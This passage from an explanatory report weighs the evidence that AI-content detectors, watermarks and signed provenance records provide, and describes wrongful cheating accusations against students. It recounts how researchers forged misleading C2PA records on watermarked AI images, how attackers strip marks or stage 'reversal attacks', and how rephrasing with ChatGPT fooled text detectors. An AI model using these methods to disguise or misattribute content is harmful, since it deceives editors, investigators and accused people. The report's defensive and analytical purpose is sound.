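which is close to the observed 42. Treating the detectors as independent would mean starting from 0.04 and multiplying by 28 and 65, which gives 73 again.

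Learned weights are only useful for material like the material they were fitted on. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined five scores from three image detectors, using decision trees instead of the logistic formula. They first fitted the trees on a separate collection and tested them on 2,000 real and generated faces. The combination classified 94.7% correctly, the same as its best single score. After they refitted the trees on some faces from the test collection, the combination classified about 98% of the remaining faces correctly, against 97% for the best single score calibrated on the same faces. On 80 screenshots, neither the combination nor any of the individual scores did clearly better than chance. The results on faces may be inflated, because the real and generated images had different compression settings.

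They also found that the system mishandled missing scores. On a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth put the chance of AI at 2%, yet the system reported a 99.85% chance because it had not been trained to handle missing scores. Three of the missing scores came from versions of the same detector, which all failed at the same preprocessing step. Singh and colleagues recommend giving no verdict unless at least two detectors of different design return a score. Recording a crash as a score of zero wrongly treats a software fault as evidence that a human made the item.

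A Bayesian network, like the earlier one for two laboratories testing DNA from the same tube, is more useful when investigators understand why the signals are related but have few examples. It can include the possibility of a forged watermark even if no training collection contains one, but an investigator has to supply the probability. Logistic fusion avoids that judgement when investigators have plenty of suitable examples. Without good examples or a good account of the causes, a vote is at least easy to check, provided someone has measured the error rate of the vote itself.

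### When many detectors share a blind spot

The overlap between A and B mainly affected false alarms, but detectors can also miss the same fakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The AI images had circulated online, many of them with claims about news events. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. If the detectors' errors were independent, their individual miss rates would predict this for only about 12% of the AI images.

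Suppose that nearly all genuine photographs also get at least 18 "real" verdicts out of 24. Such a result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, which makes an AI origin somewhat less likely, but an editor who saw 18 experts agree would probably draw a much stronger conclusion. Local edits were especially hard to detect. In 17 of the collection's 20 pairs of an edited image and its original, most detectors judged both versions real.

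Detectors that use different kinds of evidence can catch AI content that others miss. The ten conventional image detectors all missed the same 94 AI images, but Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of them. General-purpose models can also use information about events. Kimi, another such model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the fire. But flagging every image that either of two detectors flags also combines their false alarms. When Yu and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on AI and genuine images, pairing an image detector with a general-purpose model this way beat the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairings.

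Several detectors may also rely on the same clue. OpenAI's GPT rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the picture after the researchers cropped the mark out. An investigator who treats the visible mark and GPT's rejection as separate signals counts the mark twice.

### Adding a commercial detector and SynthID

Ali also tested two other services on a smaller sample, 200 of the AI images and 200 of the Flickr photographs, because both services limited the number of checks. They were a commercial detector from Hive and OpenAI's online check for SynthID, the Google watermark that OpenAI now adds to its images.

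| Result | AI images (of 200) | Human images (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Hive flags | 168 | 0 |
| SynthID detected | 36 | 0 |
| At least one of five signals | 196 | 56 |
| At least two | 183 | 4 |
| At least three | 138 | 0 |
| At least four | 34 | 0 |

The two-signal rule classified 94.8% of the images correctly and Hive alone 92.0%, which Ali counts in favour of corroboration. That comparison depends on the even mix of AI and human images. The rule catches 15 more AI images than Hive alone and wrongly flags four more human ones. If these rates held among 10,000 images of which 1% were AI-generated, the rule would catch about 8 more AI images and wrongly flag about 200 more human ones. Hive alone would have been the better choice for someone deciding whether to accuse a photographer.

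Hive may do less well on generators that weren't in its training data. It identified GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 images it correctly flagged, so it was probably trained on that model's output. The small test may also be unrepresentative, since Detector B wrongly flagged 11% of the human-made images in it, twice the rate in the full collection.

SynthID detected a mark in none of the 200 human images, but with a sample that small, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.83%. It detected a mark in 18% of the AI images, so this test alone supports a likelihood ratio of only about 10. A detected mark is probably much stronger evidence than that. Google has evaluated a version of SynthID for partner companies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the same 18% detection rate, the likelihood ratio would be 180.

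The detection rate was low mainly because OpenAI started adding marks partway through the period. None of the 145 AI images posted from 21 to 24 April 2026 had a detectable mark, but 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April did. A missing mark was therefore no evidence before 25 April, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and had a ratio of about 0.35 from that day on. Pooling the two periods gives 0.82, which is wrong for both. The 0.35 is approximate because people may post an image days after making it.

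Outsiders could not have known about the change at the time, because OpenAI announced it only on 19 May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In its developer instructions, *Content provenance*, OpenAI now tells users to consider an image's creation date. To do that, they also need to know when each product began adding marks.

### How far the figures apply elsewhere

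The AI images come from a collection that Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*. They accepted an image if the person posting it credited GPT-Image-2, or if the post mentioned the model and X showed a "Made with AI" badge. X removes signed metadata, so they could not use it to confirm where the images came from. Both criteria also admit photographs that someone edited with the model. Some of the AI images counted as misses in the detector tests may therefore be mostly genuine photographs.

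The human images were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, and they differ from the AI images in age and subject as well as origin. About a third of the AI images in the collection by Zewde and colleagues are posters, infographics and other text-heavy graphics, and only about one in seven is a photorealistic portrait. A detector can therefore do well on this comparison partly by distinguishing a 2026 poster from a 2010 holiday snapshot. Its false positive rate could be quite different on posters that people designed or photographs from current phones.

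Ali also leaves open whether two detectors are better than one strict detector. Raising B's cut-off would also reduce its false flags, and might miss fewer AI images than requiring both detectors to flag an image. The cut-off can matter a lot, as C's results show. C's scores separated AI images from photographs, but at a much lower point than its default cut-off, so it flagged few images.

### A valid record on a watermarked image

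Signals can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Integrity Clash", in which a file has a validly signed record that suggests human work and a watermark that indicates AI.

They produced such files without breaking any cryptography. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added Meta's invisible Pixel Seal watermark, and signed a C2PA record that listed each image as edited by a program called PhotoEditor. They left out the field that would disclose AI generation, as the C2PA specification allows. The public Content Credentials checking site displayed the result as a human edit and didn't mention AI. It warned only that it did not recognise the signer, and a certificate from a trusted supplier would have removed that warning.

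A record and a watermark can combine in four ways:

| Valid record | AI watermark | What a checker knows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing from either signal |
| No | Yes | A mark indicates AI, with no history of the file |
| Yes | No | A signer's account of the file, with nothing to compare it to |
| Yes | Yes | Consistent if the record discloses AI; an Integrity Clash if it doesn't |

Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint audit that reads both signals and applies this table. They tested it on 3,500 files in seven sets of 500. One set had neither signal, one had only the watermark, one had the watermark and an honest record, and one had the watermark and the misleading record. In the other three sets, they compressed the images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before attaching the misleading record. The audit classified every file correctly.

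The perfect score is unsurprising because all seven sets came from the same 500 pictures, the researchers had chosen the watermark's code themselves, and the watermark survived every edit they tried. The sets included no genuine photographs and no files with only a record. The test shows that software can easily spot the contradiction, but it can't show how often a contradiction means that somebody is cheating.

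How strongly an AI watermark combined with metadata that doesn't mention AI suggests an image is AI-generated depends on how often honest work produces the same combination. A photographer might remove a lamp post with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then export the picture from a program that records only an edit. If 5% of the AI-generated images that reach a newsroom have this combination and 0.1% of genuine photographs do, it is 50 times as common among the AI-generated images. If AI retouching is common and 2% of genuine photographs have it, it is only 2.5 times as common. An editor would do better to ask for the original file than to decide in advance which signal to trust.

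Multiplying a typical likelihood ratio for a signed record by a typical one for a watermark would be a mistake, because the strength of the record as evidence depends on what it contains. A record from a camera can be strong evidence that an image is a photograph. But a record that mentions only an edit may be about as common on AI images as on genuine ones, in which case it adds nothing to the evidence from the watermark.

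Some public tools now check for both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks, but they leave users to compare the results. OpenAI's checking service reports the two results separately, with no overall verdict. If someone re-signs an OpenAI image with another company's certificate, the service would report C2PA as "not detected", because it looks for records issued by OpenAI, but it could still report SynthID as "detected". It can also name the other signer, so a careful user could notice the conflict.

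### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues at Microsoft analysed a larger set of outcomes by adding a third signal, a fingerprint. This is a short code calculated from the picture and stored in a database. Similar pictures get similar codes, so a checker can find a known image even after someone has resized it. But different pictures sometimes get the same code, and small edits that change an image's meaning may leave the code unchanged.

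They listed 60 combinations of results from the signed record, the watermark and the fingerprint, including cases where a check fails or a database entry is missing. Twenty of these give high confidence, in one of two ways:

- In 16 combinations, the file has a valid signed record whose hash matches the file.
- In four, the file's own record is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash does match.

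The fingerprint never determines whether a result is in the high-confidence group, but it can produce a "possible match" for a person to examine. The 20 combinations are also a poor guide to how many files will get a confident answer, because the 60 combinations aren't equally common. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until more cameras and programs adopt C2PA.

"High confidence" here means that the file is the one somebody signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged, though they may still be false or incomplete. In this scheme, a checker that finds a valid record doesn't need to look for a watermark, so an Integrity Clash signed with a trusted certificate would pass with high confidence. Young and colleagues assume that a secure online service generated and signed the file, which would make a misleading record unlikely. For files from elsewhere, the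 joint audit is safer because it continues checking the file after the signature has passed.

### Making a real photograph look synthetic

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for tricks that make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. For example, an attacker can open a real photograph of an event in an AI editor and erase a trivial detail. The editor adds a watermark and signs a record correctly stating that AI modified the picture. A checking tool that reads only the watermark may then label the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified, and the attacker can use that label to dismiss the whole event.

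The two signals agree in this case, but their agreement doesn't help determine whether AI made the whole picture or only erased one pebble. If the editing software watermarks and signs everything it produces, both signals will appear either way. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those hypotheses, and so do both together. The contents of the signed record can settle the question if the checker shows a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed.

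Another version of the attack leaves the photograph unchanged. The attacker asks an AI system for a near-copy, submits the copy to a detector and publishes the correct "AI" result as if it applied to the original. Combining more detectors would not help, because they would all correctly identify the copy as AI-generated. A signed record on the original gives the photographer evidence to dispute the claim.

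Conversely, attackers can strip the marks from an AI image and sign it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. The gaps in revocation checks described earlier make this easier.

### Whether to show people weak evidence

Because of such attacks, Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. A damaged watermark or a possible fingerprint match could mislead people who treat any result as conclusive. The experiments by Martire and colleagues described earlier support this worry, because people often took weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

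Forensic examiners traditionally take the opposite approach and report weak signals, because these can add up. Suppose a human rights investigator has a video with no signed record, and three independent findings each favour authenticity by a ratio of 4. Together they favour it by a ratio of 64. A tool that suppressed each finding as too weak would leave the investigator with nothing. The investigator also couldn't tell whether "no result" meant that the tool had found no signal or had hidden one.

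Young and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want companies to give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals, and they suggest that tools for journalists and civil society groups might show more than tools for the public. They also worry that people will come to distrust genuine footage that has no record, such as recordings that witnesses to atrocities made without suitable equipment.

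Their rule makes sense for a label in a social media feed, because viewers see the label for a second or two and cannot judge whether two signals share a cause. The rule makes much less sense for an editor or investigator who has time to gather other evidence and must defend the decision. That person should also get the weak results, with their error rates and any known overlap between them. For example, a service that reports flags from both A and B should add that they use the same underlying model and give the measured joint ratio of 42. Otherwise its users are likely to treat the flags as two separate confirmations.

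## How sure is sure enough to act

The right action depends on both the probability and how much harm each possible mistake would do. If there is a 48% chance that a student used forbidden AI, asking the student about the essay may be sensible, but filing a misconduct complaint would be reckless.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the student broke the rules. If the instructor files a complaint, there is a 1 − p chance that it is a false positive, a complaint against an honest student. If the instructor lets the matter go, there is a chance p that this is a miss. Weighting the cost of each mistake by its probability, filing is better when

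**(1 − p) × cost of a false positive < p × cost of a miss**

Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, the posterior probability above which the instructor should act:

**p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)**

If a false complaint is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Some legal theorists apply the same formula to trials. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, a criminal court considers convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so its threshold is 90%.

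In odds form, the posterior odds must exceed the ratio of the two costs, so the evidence needs to have at least this strength:

**required likelihood ratio = cost ratio / prior odds**

If acting wrongly is 10 times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the likelihood ratio must be at least 90 to justify acting when the prior probability is 10%, and at least 990 when it is 1%. A flag from the instructor's detector has a likelihood ratio of exactly 90, so it only just meets the threshold when the prior probability is 10%.

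In the earlier count of 1,000 essays at this base rate, the detector caught 90 AI-written essays, missed 10 and falsely flagged 9 human ones. If a miss does 1 unit of harm and a false complaint does 10, filing on every flag does 9 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 100 units of harm. Never filing misses all 100 AI-written essays, which also does 100 units of harm.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, a 91% threshold ensures that, on average, no more than 1 in 11 complaints is against an honest student. The threshold comes from counting a false complaint as 10 times as bad as a miss, but that doesn't mean there will be ten misses for every false complaint. Here there is about one miss for each.

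The harm from each kind of error differs between institutions. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) suggests that a university may worry most about false accusations, and a journal about fabricated citations that end up in the literature. A detector's built-in cut-off can't suit both. Nakajima and Mizuno fixed their detectors' false positive rate at 1%, which is a good basis for comparing the detectors but doesn't account for the harm from errors or for base rates.

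Some institutions nevertheless tie severe penalties directly to a score. According to *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), students in China can lose their degrees if a detector scores their thesis above 20%. The same paper reports that commercial detectors have given scores above 50% to classical Chinese texts, including one from the year 675.

Moving the cut-off also can't help if the detector doesn't measure what the rule forbids. A journal that allows light AI editing but forbids AI drafting needs a detector that can tell the two apart. Karr and colleagues tried several cut-offs on abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged about 80% of the lightly edited abstracts at every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.5, GPTZero flagged about half of the lightly edited abstracts, but missed 38% of all the abstracts that a model had edited or written.

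### One signal, several actions

The same flag can justify one action but not another, because the harm of acting on a wrong flag, relative to the harm of not acting on a correct one, depends on the action. The ratios of these harms in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost of a false positive to cost of a miss | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate | At a 1% base rate |
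|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a colleague review the essay | 1 to 5 | 17% | 1.8 | 20 |
| Ask the student about it | 1 to 3 | 25% | 3 | 33 |
| Label a post "possibly AI-generated" | 1 to 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| Remove the post | 4 to 1 | 80% | 36 | 396 |
| File a misconduct complaint | 10 to 1 | 91% | 90 | 990 |
| Expel the student | 99 to 1 | 99% | 891 | 9,801 |

At a 1% base rate, a flag with a ratio of 90 justifies a review or a question, but not a complaint. To support such choices, *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* recommends replacing the verdict "AI detected" with a report that gives a probability and the weaknesses of that estimate. The paper's example report gives a 38% probability of prohibited drafting and notes that calibration is weak for texts under 300 words. Given the costs in the table, that probability would justify asking the author but not accusing them.

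Each threshold is the probability above which one action is better than doing nothing. When a probability is above several thresholds, the decision-maker also has to compare the actions with each other. At 95%, filing a complaint is better than doing nothing, but talking to the student first may be better still.

### Gathering more evidence, waiting and declining to judge

Suppose 110 flagged students each have a 91% chance of having used AI, so about 100 of them did and 10 did not. In the units used above, filing against all of them does 100 units of harm, and so does letting them all go. The instructor could instead talk to each student and file only against those who can't explain their essay. Suppose 90% of the honest students and 20% of the AI users explain it well. The instructor then files against 1 honest student and lets 20 AI users go, which does 30 units of harm. The conversations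 prevent 70 units of harm, or about 0.64 per student, so they are worth holding if the burden of each is less than about two-thirds of the harm of a miss.

A further test is useful only if some result would change the decision. At a 1% base rate, a flagged student has a 48% chance of having used AI. A poor explanation is eight times as common among AI users as among honest students, so hearing one would raise the probability to 88%. That is still below the 91% threshold for filing, so no answer from the student would change the decision. The conversation would then help only if another check could follow it.

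The best next test is one that fails for different reasons than the first. A second detector is easy to run, but it may share the first one's errors. Agreement between detectors can still add evidence, since the two overlapping image detectors described earlier were stronger evidence together than either was alone. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) are therefore too harsh in *Heads we win, tails you lose* when they compare such agreement to agreement within "a group of phrenologists". Their doubts about drafts are more convincing, because AI agents can now produce a realistic revision history, and a student whom nobody told to keep drafts may have none. They accept that staff can ask students to speak about their work as part of an assessment, but want students under investigation to have a right to silence.

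Waiting can bring in new evidence. An editor who holds a photograph for an hour may receive the original file, and publishing a fake is hard to undo. Waiting makes less sense if the photograph shows an approaching flood and readers need to evacuate.

Sometimes the decision-maker can decline to judge. An instructor might ask the student to write a replacement essay under supervision, which costs everyone some time whether or not the student used AI. This is the cheapest option when

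**cost of declining / cost of a miss < p < 1 − cost of declining / cost of a false positive**

If declining to judge is half as bad as a miss, and a false complaint is still ten times as bad as a miss, the instructor should decline when the probability is between 50% and 95%. At 91%, a student would write a new essay instead of facing a complaint. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* reports that the detector company Turnitin similarly tells instructors to give students the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear.

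Many universities require evidence that misconduct is more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that detector flags can never meet this standard because nobody knows the base rate. But in their own example, which has the same error rates as the instructor's detector, a flag makes misconduct more likely than not whenever the base rate is above 1.1%, so an instructor doesn't need to know the exact figure. For a flag to make misconduct more than 91% likely, the base rate must be above 10%, which is harder to establish.

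Their objection that the published false positive rates come from old student writing is harder to answer. If the false positive rate for today's students were 5% instead of 1%, the base rate of AI-written work would have to be above 5% for flagged work to be more than 50% likely to be AI-written, and above 36% for it to be more than 91% likely.

### Is a high probability enough to blame someone?

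The threshold formula uses only probabilities and the harm done by mistakes. Many philosophers think that blaming a person requires something more. They argue for this with the proof paradoxes, imaginary lawsuits in which the probability is high enough but a verdict against the defendant seems wrong.

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission price. There is a 50.1% probability that he didn't pay, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more probable than not. But if the organisers can win against him, they can win against everyone else too, and collect 1,000 admissions when 499 people have already paid.

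Cohen blames the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Under this rule, the organisers have the better case just because the spectator's is slightly worse, although neither side has evidence about what he did. Cohen would have courts compare the strength of the two sides' arguments, which allows both cases to be weak.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of another well-known case, in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will rely on the witness but typically not on the market share, even though the chance of error is the same. Ordinary people share this reluctance, which, as the philosopher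 Ross notes, psychologists call the Wells effect.

In Thomson's version of the case (*Liability and Individualized Evidence*, 1986), a taxi causes a crash in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. She argues that this market share lacks a causal link to the accident. If the taxi was red, that would explain why it looked red to a witness, but neither the accident nor Red Cab's market share explains the other. Statistics can sometimes have such a link. If a company's workforce is far whiter than the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular Black applicant.

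Thomson accepts that a witness may be less reliable than a statistic, but she worries that a verdict based on bare statistics is true only by luck. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other 5, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts the first man of murder has a 95% chance of being right, but nothing connects the fatal pellet to his gun. Thomson also holds that the worse a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal, the surer the jury must be that its evidence has the right link to the crime.

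Enoch and colleagues call a belief "sensitive" if the person would probably not have held it had it been false, and they apply the same test to a court's finding. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, so a finding based on the witness is sensitive. Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses, so a finding based on its market share is not.

However, they don't think that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They consider it a kind of fetishism to choose, for your children, a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence over one that convicts fewer innocent people. They distrust statistics instead because people need an incentive to obey the law. If 98% of a crowd climbs the fence and courts convict on that basis, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket. They leave open whether moral blame, unlike a legal finding,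 requires sensitive evidence.

### How legal probabilists reply

Legal probabilists hold that standards of proof are probability thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them would give up the intuition, in the bus example, that we should prefer an eyewitness to equally good statistics. They argue that this preference may be a bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and that using statistics should make verdicts more accurate overall.

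Most try to explain the intuition instead. David Kaye argues that when a plaintiff offers nothing but a market share, the lack of other evidence is suspicious and should lower the probability. This explains the bus case, where the plaintiff may not have looked for witnesses, but not the rodeo case, where there is nothing more to find. Others argue that a standard of proof should apply to the likelihood ratio instead of the posterior probability. Blue Bus would own 70% of the buses whether or not one of its buses caused the harm, so they give its market share a ratio of 1. Christian Dahlman replies that, on plausible assumptions, the ratio is well above 1.

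Hunt and Mostyn (2019) argue that following the laws of probability keeps judges in English family courts from contradicting themselves. They do not claim that Bayesian reasoning is sufficient, or even necessary, for good fact-finding.

### Is a detector flag like a base rate or like a witness?

In each of these three classes, the instructor has only the evidence in the table, and the probability that a given student used AI is 91%. Both detectors have a detection rate of 90%.

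| Evidence against the student | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Chance that an honest student meets the same standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from a detector with a 1% false positive rate | 10% | 90 | 91% | 1% |
| Flag from a detector with a 9% false positive rate | 50% | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| No test, but 10 in 11 students used AI | 91% | 1 | 91% | 100% |

The threshold formula gives the same answer for all three students, and in each class about 1 in 11 complaints would be against an honest student. But the classes are very different for honest students. In the third, as at the rodeo, following the rules doesn't protect them. Cohen, Thomson, and Enoch and colleagues could all object to a complaint there. A probabilist can agree by counting the loss of any incentive to be honest as a further harm of acting.

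In the first class, the flag is much more like a witness's testimony. It responds to this particular essay, and the detector would probably not have flagged the essay if the student had written it alone. The flag also has the causal link that Thomson wants. The detector flags 90 of 100 AI-written essays and would have flagged only about 1 of the 100 if people had written them, so AI use caused at least 89 of the 90 flags. This assumes that the AI-written essays would otherwise have resembled the human essays in the test. Students also have a reason to be honest, because writing their own essays cuts their chance of a flag from 90% to 1%.

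*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) distinguishes predictive evidence, such as belonging to a group with a high crime rate, from diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint left during the crime. People are less uneasy about diagnostic evidence, and a flag is diagnostic.

The flagged students are a group, 91% of whom used AI, and the instructor can't tell them apart, just as the rodeo organisers couldn't tell the spectators apart. But if that were a reason not to act on a flag, it would also be a reason not to act on a witness's testimony. Of every 100 buses that the 70% reliable witness identifies as Blue Bus, about 30 belong to someone else.

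A better reason to compare a flag to a base rate is that detectors react to style, and a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Suppose the 1% false positive rate comes entirely from 1 student in 100 whose own prose always triggers the detector. The detector would flag that student however honestly they worked, so the flag is as fixed as the company's market share. An instructor who knew this about the student would ignore the flag and return to the base rate of 10%, so probabilists and their critics agree in this case.

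Garland notes that the instructor usually doesn't know how the student writes. In that case, the two sides disagree. A probabilist averages over all students and gets 91% again. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, reject such averaging for witnesses. They argue that if nobody knows how far away a witness stood or how good the light was, we can't tell whether the testimony is evidence at all. By the same reasoning, a flag would be worthless if nobody knows how the detector treats this student's writing.

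Di Bello and colleagues ask too much as a general rule, because some conditions are always unknown. If a detector rarely flags similar students, the average is still evidence about this one. But if the tests included no one like the student, perhaps because the student writes in a second language, there is no relevant average. Di Bello and colleagues are then right, and the instructor should treat the strength of the flag as unknown.

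On another theory, a flag resembles a base rate even if it reacts to the essay. Enoch and colleagues discuss Martin Smith's proposal that evidence is good when its failure would call for an explanation. If a witness names the wrong bus company, we want to know what went wrong, but if we rely on market share, we already expect to be wrong 30% of the time. A false flag from a detector with a published error rate is more like the second case, since its maker told everyone to expect some. But an honest student would hardly care whether the mistake called for an explanation, and it is hard to see why the instructor should care about that more than about how often mistakes happen.

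Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish taking precautions from assigning blame. Someone might reasonably be more alert in an area with many robberies, but a person robbed there would have no grounds to accuse a bystander just for fitting a local profile. Likewise, if most of a class uses AI, the instructor has good reason to supervise the next exam, and can do so without accusing anyone.

Before blaming a student, the instructor needs to know how the detector scores that student's own writing. The instructor can run it on several pieces the student wrote under supervision, of similar length and on similar subjects. If it flags those too, its flag on the essay is almost no evidence that the student used AI. If it flags none of them, the student's own prose probably doesn't always trigger it, so the flag on the essay is stronger evidence of AI use.

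## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

An instructor with one flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that the student used AI. A university that runs a detector on every essay also has to consider how many honest students it will flag. With enough essays, that number is large even if the false positive rate is small.

### How many people a small error rate affects

Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism software in April 2023 and claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University disabled the detector. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied the claimed rate to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin in 2022 and estimated that about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. The calculation was hypothetical because the detector didn't exist in 2022, but it was reasonable to treat nearly all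 the papers as human work because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for the same detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) estimated that a 1% false-positive rate would have produced almost 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin checked in autumn 2024. That estimate is slightly too high, since some of the assessments were presumably AI-written. If 10% were, the figure would be about 1,340. Neither university counted actual false flags, and a flag leads to an accusation only if someone acts on it.

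The risk to one student also grows over a degree. Suppose a student writes 40 essays alone and the detector's errors are independent from one essay to the next. At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. At 0.1%, it is 4%. If the errors instead occur because the detector flags every essay by a few students with a particular style, most students are safe.

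### The Adelphi case

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in an essay for a course on world civilization. Newby is autistic and had help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero. Three days later the professor met Newby and reported him for misconduct. According to the professor's report, Newby denied using AI to write the essay but said he had used Grammarly. Grammarly corrects people's writing as well as generating text, so this was hardly an admission that AI wrote the essay.

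Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university's integrity officer still notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed, but the same officer turned him down, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

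CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned a second offence could mean expulsion. On 28 January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, a New York judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also broken its own rules by denying Newby an adviser, ignoring the two favourable detector results and letting one person decide both the case and the appeal.

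Marber decided only that the university had no rational basis for its finding and had not followed its own procedures. She made no finding on how accurate Turnitin is or on whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not.

### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained internal documents from Australian Catholic University showing nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. According to Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, the university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals but did not say how many of the accused were innocent. The number of dismissals is a poor estimate of that figure, because a student who cheated may have the case dismissed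 for lack of evidence and an honest student may fail to persuade the investigators.

One paramedic student received a report that highlighted 84% of an essay as AI-written. The student asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. The student then supplied dozens of pages of material to show that the work was genuine. Integrity officers also emailed students asking for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The university says it no longer does this.

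The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, but the documents indicate that staff regularly relied on its report alone. Even if the university is right about the final decisions, students had to defend themselves first, and some waited months for an answer. The university dropped the detector in March 2025.

### Writers who can't prove it

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client confirmed screening the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the sample but believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. Clients don't have to give reasons or hear appeals, so it is hard to know how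 often detector results determine the outcome in such cases.

In 2026 readers ran a winning story from the Commonwealth Short Story Prize through Pangram, which scored it as 100% AI-generated. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* reports that the prize's organisers and the magazine *Granta* stood by the story, noting that detectors are imperfect. Disregarding the flag for that reason would be the defense attorney's fallacy, since a fallible test can still provide strong evidence. But a score alone doesn't justify publicly naming someone as a cheat.

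An outsider can be sure a flag is false only when the text was written before AI could produce such text. The science blogger Janelle Shane ran passages from her 2019 book through a detector, which rated one of them as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and that text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. Tests on old published writing may therefore overstate how often such a detector wrongly flags new essays.

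### Who gets flagged more often

*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), a November opinion article, reports that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Goldbach credits the figure to HEPI, a British higher education think tank, which published it that August in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a guest article by the founder of an education technology company. That article links to a 2023 study in the journal *Patterns*. The figure therefore describes detectors that are more than three years old, and because it is an average of seven products, it doesn't give the error rate of any one of them.

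The essays came from TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and the same detectors were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. Do explains that people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their text more predictable. The researchers warned against using detectors in education, according to Fortune (2023), and found that asking ChatGPT to make a text more literary could fool the detectors.

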